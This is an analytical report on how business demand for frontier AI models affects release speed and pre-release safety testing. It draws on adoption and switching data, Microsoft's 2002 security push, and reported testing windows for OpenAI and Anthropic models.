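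Only 11% of teams left their supplier in a year, but the market was growing so fast that a supplier could lose market share without losing customers. Menlo estimated that business spending on models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Multiplying those totals by Menlo's market shares gives an increase of about $1.8 billion in Anthropic's sales and about $0.9 billion in OpenAI's. OpenAI's share fell by nine percentage points even though its sales grew by three quarters. More than half of the spending in mid-2025 was new, and a company starting a project can pick whichever model is best that month, so a supplier whose model is a month late can miss that business.

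Large companies also seem to upgrade quickly, based on newer figures. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Wang and colleagues note that many companies adopted OpenAI's earlier models early on and find that they still "work well enough". The comparison favors Anthropic, however, because Sonnet 4.5 had been on sale since September 2025 and GPT-5.2 only since December. Nearly half of OpenAI's large customers had a model less than two months old in production, which is quick for companies of this size.

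Most large companies also divide their work among suppliers. In the same survey, 81% were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Smaller companies are doing something similar. In January 2026, 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. By October, the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is about half, or more, of the businesses that bought AI. In February, Kharazian thought businesses might be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one. If so, few had settled by the autumn.

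A company that already has accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic can move work between them without a new contract or security review. Kharazian, writing about programmers' tools in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between the two companies' models minimal. Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising. Both could be true, since a programmer can open a different tool, but a company that has built its instructions, checks and data connections around one model must retest them all when it switches.

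The quickest customers switch models within weeks. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. For example, GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, became available on June 16, 2026. Its daily traffic grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month, and it handled 76% of all June traffic for its model family (Vercel, 2026). The fastest such shift Vercel had previously charted was to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached a similar share only in its second month.

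With a half-life this short, delaying a release could greatly reduce a model's use. If rivals' progress made a model obsolete at this rate from the day it was ready, whether or not it was on sale, a four-week delay would lose 37% of its lifetime use (1 − 2^(−4/6) ≈ 0.37). This is close to a worst case, because a model often loses its traffic to the same developer's next version, and the developer keeps the customer. Vercel's users are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Vercel found that its high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average.

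Sudden changes in market share can also mislead. Between late September and late October 2026, Anthropic's share of token spending in Ramp's data rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Yet OpenAI processed about a quarter more tokens than before, because total volume grew by 37% and its share of that volume fell only from 40.2% to 37.2%. Its average price per token fell by 42%, either because it cut prices or because customers chose its cheaper models. The swing also barely shows in Kharazian's figures for the whole of October, in which spending on each company's tokens rose by about 2% or less.

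### Reasons for switching

Menlo also asked organisations why they moved to a new model. In its 2024 report, they most often cited security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). By mid-2025, performance led with 61%, ahead of price (36%) and security and compliance (22%), according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. On the face of it, buyers cared much less about safety within a year.

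The two results are not closely comparable. The 2024 wording, "moving to a new LLM" (large language model), could include an upgrade from the same supplier, while heise describes the 2025 answers as reasons for changing supplier. The answer "security and safety" also became "security and compliance", and performance and capabilities, which were separate answers in 2024, may have been combined. The 2024 report was about enterprises, but the 2025 survey included AI startups, which usually have fewer compliance staff and depend more on how well a model performs.

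Sample size matters too. The four leading reasons in 2024 were within five percentage points of each other, so security's first place meant little. In 2025, 11% of the 150 teams had changed supplier, or about 17. If Menlo asked only those teams for their reasons, the 61% who named performance were about ten teams, and the margin of error is more than 20 points either way. If all 150 answered, the margin is about eight points and performance was clearly ahead, but many teams would have been explaining a change they had never made.

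Buyers may also have come to treat security as a minimum requirement. Once every leading supplier passes a company's security review, security gives the company no reason to prefer one over another, even if it would reject any supplier that failed. The Andreessen Horowitz survey fits this explanation, since about 80% of the companies surveyed were comfortable using models hosted by the developer itself, up from about 40% in March 2024, and respondents gave data security as one reason for preferring closed models. If so, a developer that already met the minimum would gain few customers from further security work, and more from a better model.

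Neither survey asked buyers whether they would accept a later release in return for more safety testing. A manager who ticked "security and safety" may have been thinking of leaked customer files. Spending longer testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example, would not prevent such leaks. Even the 2024 result is therefore weak evidence that business customers reward caution that protects third parties.

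### Slow adopters and cheaper models

Several facts count against the second link. When the Census Bureau surveyed American businesses in the autumn of 2026, three quarters had not recently used AI or did not know whether they had. Those that do adopt it seem to follow their own plans rather than developers' launches. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the adoption rate in June was in line with that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The rate later that year was between about 21% and 25%. If each major launch brought in a wave of new customers, firms would probably have predicted their own AI use less accurately.

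Payment data give some support to the opposite view. AI adoption among businesses on Ramp stalled at 45% in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) noted that adoption had risen rapidly earlier in the year, when models improved greatly, and that the effect of that improvement had since faded. But this timing does not show that better models caused the rise, and cheaper subscriptions or better sales teams could have had the same effect.

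Much of the work also goes to models that are not the best available. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz looked at OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models and is popular with startups and independent programmers. About 84% of its tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. On Vercel's gateway, models from DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese developer, handled 22.6% of tokens in June 2026.

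Token counts are a poor measure of revenue, however. If 84% of tokens each cost 2.5% as much as the remaining 16%, the expensive 16% bring in about 88% of the revenue. Actual prices vary more than this, but spending data show the same pattern. On Ramp, the top model lines of Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026, slightly more than the month before. This figure groups spending by model line rather than version, so it may include older versions of Opus as well as new ones.

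Cheap models have not yet taken many business customers from the leading labs. Chinese open models accounted for 1% of business usage in Menlo's November 2025 survey. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were sensitive to cost, but found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Pressure to compete on price may grow as AI spreads beyond programming, and an early launch is worth less when price decides more of the sales. Customer-service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects such teams to prefer fast, cheap models to the most capable ones. Developers also compete on discounts. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes OpenAI as more flexible on discounts while Anthropic was taking a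 hard line.

### How a minority of buyers could set the pace

Developers need only the few customers who supply most of their revenue to want the newest model. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which is consistent with the concentration of large accounts in Anthropic's prospectus. The top 1% of AI buyers on Ramp spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month, while the median buyer spends $16.32. If a developer lost a fifth of the top group's spending to a rival, its revenue would fall by 16%, compared with 4% if it lost a fifth of its other customers' spending.

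Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a model that appeals to one will probably appeal to many of the others at the same time. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. These teams can compare models faster than most buyers. A software team can give a new model last month's programming tasks and see within hours how many of its answers pass the tests, while a law firm needs a partner to read the drafts. Tully and colleagues add that users of frontier models for coding are quite insensitive to price and will pay more for better performance.

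Competition among software makers adds to the pressure. Tully and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor won customers from GitHub Copilot, which had launched earlier and had Microsoft's backing. Cursor's users could try new models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the day they came out, while Microsoft's choice of partners limited which models Copilot could offer. A toolmaker facing this kind of competition loses customers if it is slow to add a new model. When it adds one, thousands of programmers can use it that day, including some at companies that would have taken months to approve the model themselves.

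Tunguz, a venture investor, estimates that a typical frontier model holds first place for 41 days. AI models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers after five months, compared with an assumed rate of roughly 90% for ordinary business software. Many customers who leave one model may move to a newer one from the same developer. Even so, if retention is anywhere near this low, a developer whose model has fallen to second place can expect to lose work within weeks.

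The same buyers would punish a bad launch quickly. A coding company can test a new model in an afternoon and, if it breaks working code, return to the old version or try a competitor's model. That gives AI developers a reason to test thoroughly for coding errors before release, but much less reason to test for misuse by strangers, which the coding company's tests would not detect.

Customers who upgrade slowly do little to offset this pressure. A hospital that keeps its product on last year's model might value three more months of testing before the next release, but that preference would not show up in the developer's sales until the hospital upgraded, perhaps a year later.

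## Business software before AI: early release, later patches and Microsoft's 2002 security push

Decades before frontier models existed, suppliers of business software had to choose between early release and longer testing. For years many released early, and companies kept buying. In 2001, two computer worms did billions of dollars of damage to companies that used Microsoft's software, and some large customers considered leaving. In early 2002, Microsoft took 8,500 engineers off their normal work for ten weeks to look for security flaws. The episode gives some idea of when business customers can make a supplier more careful, and how long it takes.

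### Why software firms released early and repaired later

A patch is code that corrects a fault in software already on sale. Writing one takes skilled work, but sending it to a million customers costs little more than sending it to ten. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake must pay to repair every car, so it has more reason than a software company to find faults before the first sale.

An early launch also brings in revenue sooner and wins customers who then find it hard to leave. Once a company has trained its staff on one database and written programs that depend on it, a rival's product has to be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching. A supplier that spends another six months on testing may lose potential customers to rivals that release sooner.

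Customers do much of the repair work, since they have to test each patch and install it on every machine. John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, said the service had been spending more on patching and fixing security flaws than on new products, according to Route Fifty's *Services demand security in enterprise deals* (2005). Gilligan blamed software makers for delivering "relatively low-level quality" and assuming that customers would put up with later fixes, as Acohido (2002) reported in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*. Responsibility for patching is still in dispute, as the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* suggests.

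Buyers often accept software that will cost them so much later because they can't see how secure it is before they buy it. Suppose two firms sell accounting programs, and one spends an extra $5 million on a security review and charges more to cover it. Both firms tell customers that their product is secure. Customers can compare features and prices in a trial, but they can't compare the flaws that matter most, which nobody has found yet. Many will choose the cheaper program, and the careful firm will lose sales or drop the review. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) said that a company can measure its progress more easily against performance goals and feature lists than on security.

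Christopher Budd joined Microsoft's security response team in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalled that the team belonged to the Windows Server marketing organisation because no other group in the company saw the value of fixing reported flaws. Other product groups resisted so often that his team kept a list of their excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue".

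### A model of selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how a supplier decides when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. Waiting gives the supplier time to remove bugs, but customers start using and paying for the product later. The two choices reinforce each other, since a supplier that is good at patching can release earlier.

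The size of the market matters because the cost of producing a patch is largely fixed. A simplified version shows how. Suppose there are N customers, each of whom would pay g more to have the product early. The bugs that remain after patching cost each customer ℓ, which the customer deducts from what they will pay. Running the patching operation costs the supplier F, however many customers it has. Early release is then more profitable than waiting if

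N(g − ℓ) > F.

With g at $50, ℓ at $30 and F at $1 million, early release pays once there are more than 50,000 customers. For a physical product, each repair costs r, and the condition becomes N(g − ℓ − r) > 0. The number of customers doesn't affect whether this holds, so a carmaker with a million customers has no more reason to launch early than one with a thousand.

The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in *Management Science* in 2006 concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Its high price means it sells fewer copies than would be socially optimal. This makes patching less worthwhile, so it tests for longer. But it still releases a buggier product, and does more repair afterwards, than a monopolist that makes physical goods at similar costs.

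Customers may therefore be better off with a flawed program now than a sound one next year, so early release with bugs does not prove that a market has failed. In the 2003 version, Arora and colleagues add a competing firm and find that the firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and receive better support. This matches the third link in the argument about AI, that customers' preferences lead to earlier release, except that here customers gain from it.

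That favourable result is less convincing for security flaws than for ordinary bugs. If buyers can't see the flaws, they don't deduct ℓ from what they will pay, and the supplier can ignore it. Suppose flaws cost each customer $60 in the example above. Early release then destroys $10 of value per customer, before counting the cost of patching. Any supplier with more than 20,000 customers still profits from it, at least until its reputation suffers.

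Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) build their model around the fact that hackers have more reason to look for flaws in software with many users. If each customer's expected loss rises with the number of customers, early release may be sensible for a moderately popular product but a mistake for one that nearly every company uses, as was the case with Microsoft's products by 2001.

### Whether competition speeds up repairs

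Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, tested how suppliers respond to competitors once a flaw is known. One flaw often affects the products of several suppliers, some of which compete with one another while others sell to different markets. The researchers compared flaws shared by different numbers of suppliers to estimate how the presence of others affected the time each supplier took to issue a patch. Their data covered 2000 to 2003, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017).

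Both kinds of company made a difference. Customers can compare how quickly direct competitors respond, and they may penalise the slowest. A company in another market doesn't compete for the same customers, but publishing its patch reveals the flaw to attackers, so every other company with that flaw has to hurry.

An earlier version of the research, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and that the threat of disclosure brought it forward by about 24 days. A supplier whose sales of the product were 10% higher issued its patch about 2.5 days sooner. The estimates may have changed before the 2010 publication. They may also partly reflect how serious the flaws were, since a flaw that many suppliers share is likely to attract more attention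 than one in a single product.

The 52-day effect is large and is good evidence that software suppliers feared losing customers over security, but it concerns repairs after release. If Arora, Caulkins and Telang are right, a supplier that patches quickly can also release earlier, so the same competition could produce both faster repairs and a less secure first version.

Jo found a different pattern in web browsers. Among 586 browser flaws found and patched between 2007 and 2016, suppliers issued patches faster when the market was more concentrated, although a very dominant supplier was slower. Jo's model suggests why. Each of n firms chooses a level of security s, and users who are free to move divide themselves among the firms in proportion to it. In equilibrium each firm chooses

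s = √[(1 − B)(n − 1)a / (n²φ)],

where B is the share of users who will stay with their browser whatever happens, a is the revenue from each user and φ reflects the cost of security. Going from two firms to five lowers each firm's security by 20%, because a firm in a crowded market wins fewer users by improving. If half of users are loyal, security is 29% lower than if none are.

Browsers are free, and their makers earn money mainly from search advertising, so the result may not carry over to products that businesses pay for. The loyalty term probably does apply to them, since companies with high switching costs behave much like loyal users. A supplier has less reason to spend on security for customers who won't leave.

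### Two worms and a threat to leave

The worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread in July and September 2001. Both attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites, and Nimda also spread through e-mail and shared files. Acohido cites an estimate of $5 billion for their combined damage. Such figures are rough, but many companies had to take servers offline and clean them.

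In a bulletin that Bekker (2001) quotes in *Gartner*, John Pescatore, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, then urged companies that both worms had hit to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS". He named Apache, which was free, and iPlanet. Pescatore acknowledged that these products had flaws too, but said IIS needed patches "almost weekly", which made it expensive to own. Gartner wanted Microsoft to rewrite IIS completely, but did not expect it to finish before the end of 2002.

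Gartner seldom told clients to avoid a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Jim Desler, a Microsoft spokesman, called the advice extreme and said that Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed all the recommended patches. If he was right, patching after release still left a great many customers exposed, because they had not kept up with the patches. Pescatore argued that a company hit by Nimda, after the publicity about Code Red, had shown that it couldn't keep up.

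Before Code Red appeared, the insurer J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers began charging clients that used IIS up to 15% more, based on security surveys of more than 400 companies. An insurer can compare security across many companies, while a single buyer sees only its own. But the higher price reflected more than the quality of Microsoft's code. Wurzler's surveys found that administrators of Windows systems had less training and changed jobs more often than those who ran open-source systems, so patches might go uninstalled. Wurzler gave discounts to clients who could prove that their patches were up to date. No other insurer or broker told eWeek that it would change its approach to IIS.

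Microsoft responded to its customers within weeks. In late September and early October, its Windows division reviewed its security programs and held conference calls with important customers around the world, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001). It also started a program to make IIS and the next version of Windows Server more secure by default.

The Air Force was applying pressure too. In October 2001 Gilligan, then its deputy chief information officer, said government agencies should demand more secure software and be willing to pay for it, according to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001). "The initial cost may be higher," he said, but agencies should consider the whole life of the product. The willingness to pay matters because a supplier has more reason to spend money on security if it expects a better price than if it expects only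 complaints.

Gilligan became the Air Force's chief information officer in November, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year, and told senior Microsoft executives that the Air Force was raising its expectations. In an interview published in March 2002, Gilligan said that suppliers with better solutions would get the Air Force's business. This explicit warning appeared almost eight weeks after Microsoft announced its change of course, so it can't have caused the change. Gilligan's private meetings might have contributed, but Acohido gives no dates for them.

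### The memo and the ten-week halt

On January 15, 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing", his term for security, privacy and reliability, was now the company's highest priority. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002).

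There was some reason for doubt. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, though the first backed by its most senior executive. Budd, who did not know about the memo beforehand, accepts that it served partly to blunt public criticism but recalls that it ended the resistance from product groups.

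The halt in development was the most expensive result. Gates initially directed 7,000 programmers to spend February searching Windows for openings that hackers could use. A year later, he told customers in an e-mail, reproduced in CRN's *Gates Memo*, that 8,500 Windows engineers had stopped development work while the company spent ten weeks on training and analysis. That is roughly 1,600 engineer-years. Microsoft spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002.

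Engineers learned threat modelling, which means examining a design as an attacker would, and this work found half of the bugs identified during the ten weeks. Microsoft had previously switched on any feature that a customer might want, but it planned to turn off several services by default in Windows Server 2003. An attacker can't use a flaw in a service that isn't running, so the change protects customers even from flaws that nobody has found. It also makes the product slightly less convenient, which a company competing on features would normally avoid.

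These measures increased Microsoft's safety margin through more testing time and more safeguards active at launch, two of the factors that also matter for AI models. Their effect on release dates is harder to judge, because a halt in development delays a product only if nothing else was already holding it up.

### What measurably followed

Gates reported how many engineers took part, how many weeks the work took and how much it cost, but gave no count of flaws before and after. On January 25, 2003, two days after he sent the report, the Slammer worm began to spread through Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. Blaster followed that August. Budd considers both worms more damaging than those of 2001.

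Slammer is not a fair test of the new methods because it attacked a version of SQL Server that Microsoft had released before the memo. Gates had listed the next version among the products still to come out of the security review. Customers kept old software for years, so even a large improvement in new products would have taken a long time to protect most of them. In March 2003, Gilligan was still complaining of at least one newly found flaw a day that could shut down the Air Force, according to Government Executive's *Air Force CIO urges software firms to excise vulnerabilities* (2003).

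Microsoft also changed its routines over a longer period. In 2003 it began issuing patches on a fixed day each month, and in 2008 it published its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps for every stage of building a product. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) reports that the company had issued more than 7,600 public notices of individual flaws over the two decades. That total could mean that its software still had many flaws or that people were looking harder for them. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who contributed to the article, judged that exploitable bugs had become harder to find but there were more places to look.

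Budd thinks the lifecycle made Microsoft's newer products some of the most secure in the industry. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reports that experts inside and outside the company agreed that Windows had become much harder to compromise. These informed opinions don't establish how much of the improvement came from the 2002 halt, because tools and defences improved across the industry over the same years.

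Customers who didn't install patches remained vulnerable even after patching improved. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that two attacks, WannaCry and Petya, later used to spread. The attacks struck in May and June, as Jo notes, and reached hospitals in England and ports in Mumbai and Los Angeles.

The Air Force never carried out its threat. In late 2004 it combined its existing contracts with Microsoft into one that covered about 525,000 computers and would save $100 million. Lopez reported in *New agreement will strengthen network security* that Gilligan again gave security as the main reason. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had agreed to supply a version of Windows XP with secure settings already in place, so staff didn't have to adjust each machine.

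Schneier's *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* welcomed the deal as the kind of pressure governments should apply with their purchasing power. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) called it sad that the Air Force had sought a better deal from Microsoft, whose software was flawed, and argued that corporate America would have noticed if the Air Force had switched suppliers. The secure settings were useful to the Air Force, but they didn't remove flaws from the underlying code, and Microsoft kept one of its largest customers without having to fix those flaws.

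### How much of the change came from buyers

Customers' complaints alone were not enough to make Microsoft put security first. Dan Kusnetzky of IDC said that Microsoft's users had been "loudly complaining" about security for quite some time, and he was surprised that the company was only now hearing them, as Swoyer (2002) reported in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*. Customers kept buying the software during those years while Microsoft kept adding features.

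The worms changed this by making the flaws visible and expensive. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer who contributed to the company's anniversary article, recalls that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes Gates's memo to the attacks and doesn't mention any customer threatening to leave. However, a company has reason to say it was responding to danger rather than to lost sales.

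There were other causes in the same months. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, its new platform for building web services, and in *Gates*, Fisher (2002) linked the memo to that launch and to the company's poor reputation. Gates wrote that people would be unwilling or unable to use Microsoft's other work if .NET was not trustworthy. He also mentioned the September 11 attacks, which had drawn attention to the safety of critical infrastructure.

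Some of the push came from Microsoft's own engineers. In October 2001, three months before the memo, and after the .NET security team had found a series of bugs, the company paused development of .NET to train staff and look for more. Howard also co-wrote a book on secure programming, and in December he explained security flaws to Gates in a two-hour meeting. Gates read the book that weekend and within days was discussing a wider initiative with Craig Mundie, a senior executive.

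Several of these causes depended indirectly on customers. Microsoft cared about its reputation because companies might buy from someone else, and .NET would earn nothing if they didn't trust it. Customers who ran websites could switch to Apache at little licence cost, but those who used Windows on the desktop had few practical alternatives. If Microsoft had responded only to the risk of losing sales, it might have repaired IIS and left the rest alone. Its halt covered all of Windows, which suggests that it feared for its reputation well beyond web servers or that its managers and engineers had other reasons to act.

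Most likely, the worms triggered the change and the risk of losing business customers made it larger and faster. There is little evidence that the Air Force was decisive. The case offers only limited support for the idea that business customers will make AI safer, because Microsoft's customers rewarded security only after attacks had exposed weaknesses they couldn't see when they bought the software. By then the damage had reached billions of dollars.

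### Where the comparison with AI fails

In one respect, AI developers can repair their products more easily than Microsoft could. Most businesses use frontier models over the internet, so a developer can change the model or its safeguards on its own computers without waiting for thousands of administrators to install a patch. *Patching the Cloud*, a study of software that suppliers run for their customers, starts from the observation that such a supplier also bears more of the cost of defects. In the economic model, cheaper repair makes early release more attractive, while bearing more of the cost of defects makes it less so.

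Repairing a model is also less certain than repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand, so a change that blocks one harmful request may fail when a user rephrases it, or may worsen answers that customers rely on. Updates to ordinary software can cause harm too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) use this case in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* to argue for holding suppliers more accountable.

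The larger difference concerns misuse. Microsoft's customers wanted its patches for IIS, even if they were slow to install them, but the user of an AI model can be the source of the harm, as when a criminal uses it to write malicious software. The developer can block the next request but can't take back what the model has already produced. This is partly a difference of degree, since data stolen in an ordinary software breach are just as hard to recover. But a flaw in Windows did harm only when someone attacked a machine that ran it, whereas a capable model can help its user attack systems whose owners have never used the model.

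When a model's weights can be downloaded, a later fix may not reach the people who would misuse the model. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone could keep a copy and run it without the company's involvement. Moonshot can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the first one, and someone who wants the model for fraud has no reason to replace it. The case for selling first and fixing later depends on being able to fix the product, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm.

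Microsoft's customers were also the main victims of the worms, and they knew whose software had failed, so Gartner could tell them what to stop buying. A hospital hit by an attack planned with an AI model may have no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the attacker used, so it can't threaten to take its business elsewhere.

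## Safety testing time before release, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Microsoft told its customers that it had spent ten weeks on training and looking for flaws in Windows. AI developers publish much less about how long they test a model. OpenAI has the longest reported record, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. That record allows a rough check of the third and fourth links between business demand and risk, which are that customers bring release dates forward and that earlier release reduces the safety margin. Outside testers have had less time with most later models than they had with GPT-4. Where there is evidence that releases were hurried, it points more often to rivals and consumers than to business customers.

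### The Financial Times account of April 2025

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, and they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 said the tests had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the change "reckless".

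The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. Testers can gauge how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning a copy (training it further on specialised material) and measuring how much more it can do. OpenAI had promised such tests for misuse, including the development of biological weapons, but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some tests also used checkpoints, which are versions saved while the model is still being developed. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the released model may differ from the one tested.

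OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no common standard required fine-tuning.

The accounts of eight people with direct experience are good evidence that some testers had only days. They are weaker evidence that o3 was unsafe, since testers can know that time is short without knowing what a longer test would have found. The sources blamed the hurry on competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals, and TechBriefly adds DeepSeek. Neither article mentions pressure from business customers, though these companies compete for them too.

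### Reported testing times

The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. Most of the figures come from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests, and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sources for later releases also include executives' remarks in Kahn (2025), *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, and OpenAI's accounts in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

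| Release | Reported testing time | Source | What may have set the date | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | TechBriefly, from the Financial Times | No sign of hurry | ChatGPT subscribers and programmers |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About two and a half months before launch | miclchen | Google's conference the next day | All ChatGPT users and programmers |
| o3, April 2025 | From under a week to three weeks | TechBriefly; miclchen | Rival developers | ChatGPT subscribers and programmers |
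| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | miclchen | Unclear | All ChatGPT users and programmers |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | "Several weeks" of trials by business customers | Kahn | Google's Gemini 3 and loss of consumers | Professionals, through paid plans and the API |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days for one biosecurity tester | miclchen | Unclear | General public; vetted users for security work |
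| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 13 days of limited preview, after earlier tests | OpenAI | Government request delayed general sale | Selected partners, then ChatGPT users and businesses |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Limited" for two outside testers | OpenAI | Security incident delayed release | Selected organisations, then paid plans and the API |

Part of the fall from six months to a few days comes from comparing different measures. Six months was the total time testers had with GPT-4, while most later figures are the time one organisation spent on one model. For o3, the system card gives 15 days for METR's work, METR gives three weeks, and the Financial Times' sources had less than a week. All three figures could be right if OpenAI gave testers access at different times.

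Testing time has not fallen steadily since GPT-4. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, but it received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. Four weeks is about 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice describes as the appropriate minimum for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. GPT-5 seems to have had the longest documented testing period among recent models.

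Anthropic, which earns a larger share of its revenue from businesses than OpenAI does, has given some outside testers even less time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. These figures fit the idea that business demand shortens testing, but they cover only the few cases with published durations. OpenAI's shortest windows were also about as short when most of its revenue came from consumers.

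### What set the release dates

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for so long that there is little sign anyone pressured it to release the model sooner. But it launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and outside experts continued testing the model until late June. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted attention before Google's announcements, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also offered GPT-4o to free users, so business sales were not its only aim.

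OpenAI had a clearer commercial reason to release GPT-5.5. Anthropic was keeping Mythos, a similarly capable model, from general sale because of its skill at hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI chose to sell GPT-5.5 to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. A company that wanted a model this capable but had no access to Mythos could now buy one from OpenAI. However, there is no evidence that any customer's demand determined which week OpenAI released it.

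The US government slowed the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026. The White House had to approve the first users, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI had partners attack its safeguards before making the model generally available on July 9. Its announcement included praise from software companies that already had the model, such as Cursor and Lovable, and repeatedly compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI was clearly competing for business customers, but they got general access 13 days later than they might have.

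Faster research may also have made models ready sooner. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

### The "code red" of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier and had immediately added it to many of its products, including its search engine. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. He promised to release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

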